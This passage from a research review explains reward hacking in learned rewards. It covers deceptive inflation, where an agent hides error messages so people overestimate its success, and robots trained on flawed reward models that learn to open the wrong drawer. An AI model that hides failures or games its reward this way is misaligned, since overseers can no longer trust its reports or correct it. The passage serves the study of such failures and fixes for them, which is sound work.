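where $G(s)$ is the true total reward. Ordinary preference learning recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$. As an illustration, let a failed installation be worth −5 and an untouched system 0. A visible error message then scores −5. If the person gives a 20% chance to a hidden failure, the silent log scores −1. Hiding the message raises the learned score by 4 although the computer is equally broken.

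They call this deceptive inflation, where the agent raises its learned score by making people overestimate its performance more. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent sacrifices real reward to avoid being underestimated. In their second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the person suspects that silence means the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that the person would rather not read. A Minecraft agent might similarly keep turning the camera towards its half-built house when it should be fetching wood.

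Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always look the same and that the truly best policy does not also look best. Under these assumptions, they prove that at least one of the two problems must occur whenever optimising what people see leads to a worse policy than optimising the true reward. More labels can't prevent this, because the result already assumes unlimited comparisons.

Modelling what the annotator believes can help. In four small tests with a simulated annotator, ordinary preference learning chose the wrong action every time, while a version that knew the annotator's beliefs chose the right one in three. In the fourth, the labels were not enough to identify the right action, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. Using this method with real annotators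 would first require finding out what they believe about the unseen parts of a clip. It is usually simpler to show them more, as OpenAI did by adding lines to the scene. Game developers can do this easily, for instance with a second camera or a map of the player's route.

A reward can miss part of what a user wants even when it isn't learned from human comparisons. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents Pan, an agent with four billion weights, and includes a section on reward hacking. Pan's goals are pictures. During training, a frame from later in a video serves as the goal for the earlier part, and a network learns roughly how likely the player is to reach it, without anyone comparing clips. A picture of a finished wall shows only one side of it, so in principle an agent could match the picture without building the wall its user had in mind.

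### Accuracy and behaviour measured together

Accuracy is still some guide to how well a reward model will train an agent. In Bleeding Edge, more accurate reward models generally produced better agents. *RoboReward* (2026), which develops reward models that judge robots from video, found that in simulated tasks, accuracy on held-out recordings had a strong positive correlation with the performance of robots trained on the scores. But *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* found that reward models with markedly different success at predicting preferences led to similar policies across 12 control tasks. Those agents learned from fixed recordings, which can limit both the harm a bad reward does and the benefit of a good one.

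Part of the disagreement may come from which examples researchers use to measure accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks for language models test reward models on answers from other sources, whereas in training they score only answers from the model being trained. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested how much this matters and found that accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, was negatively correlated with improvement during training. Accuracy on examples close to the training prompts predicted improvement much better.

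An agent trained from scratch has a related problem, because the learned reward is least reliable early on, when the agent acts at random. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts robot rewards from images, ranked moments from expert runs much better than moments from random ones, though the training data contained both.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model called Robometer on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer scored each attempt from eight video frames and the written instruction. On the robot's initial attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, hardly better than chance. The average hid this weakness because other failures were far more common and easy to recognise. Given how often each outcome occurred, successes must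 have outscored those other failures about 91% of the time.

The researchers then trained the robot on different rewards and counted the outcomes in the simulator. Initially, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer without succeeding in another 14.1%.

| Reward used for training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
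| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on altered video | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Judged by success rate alone, training on Robometer's scores appeared to work. This result is compatible with RoboReward's positive correlation, since a robot can succeed more often and also make one particular mistake more often. The effect carried over to a physical robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of attempts to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion.

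Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a formula for training that keeps an agent close to its initial behaviour. Each kind of attempt $\tau$ ends up with probability

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the learned score and a smaller $\beta$ allows larger changes. Suppose that a success scores 0.8, opening the wrong drawer 0.75 and any other failure 0.2, with $\beta=1$. Success then rises from 17% to 25% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 20%, because both replace low-scoring failures. A reward model can rank every success above every wrong-drawer failure and still make both more common.

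This suggests checking, before training, whether any unwanted outcome in the agent's initial attempts scores higher than the attempts it would replace. Luo and colleagues used this check in nine studies and predicted the direction correctly in all of them. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, they predicted in advance which one would cause trouble. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. Someone still has to think of the unwanted outcome and identify it in the recordings, which is harder in an open-ended game than in a task with two drawers.

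Other recent work on video found cruder failures. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot solely on the judgements of a vision-language model. The predicted reward rose throughout, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models for robots need more examples of bad behaviour, tested three such models on pairs of videos. They ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62% when it used a tool. In one video, their rewards kept rising while the robot was failing.

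*CoRe* (2026) found the same problem in a video generator trained against a frozen Bradley-Terry reward model. Over 1,000 training steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of movement in the videos fell from 68 to 28 and image quality declined. Halfway through, the reward model gave average scores of 0.753 to generated videos and 0.554 to real ones. The paper proposes updating the reward model along with the generator, much as the Atari studies updated theirs along with the agent.

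The last row of the drawer table shows a fix that needs no new labels. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing, so it received a low score. Game engines can re-render a scene in the same way, so a studio could use this method when an instruction names its target, such as one of three jump pads. It would not help with a request for a beautiful waterfall, because the fault may lie in the waterfall itself.
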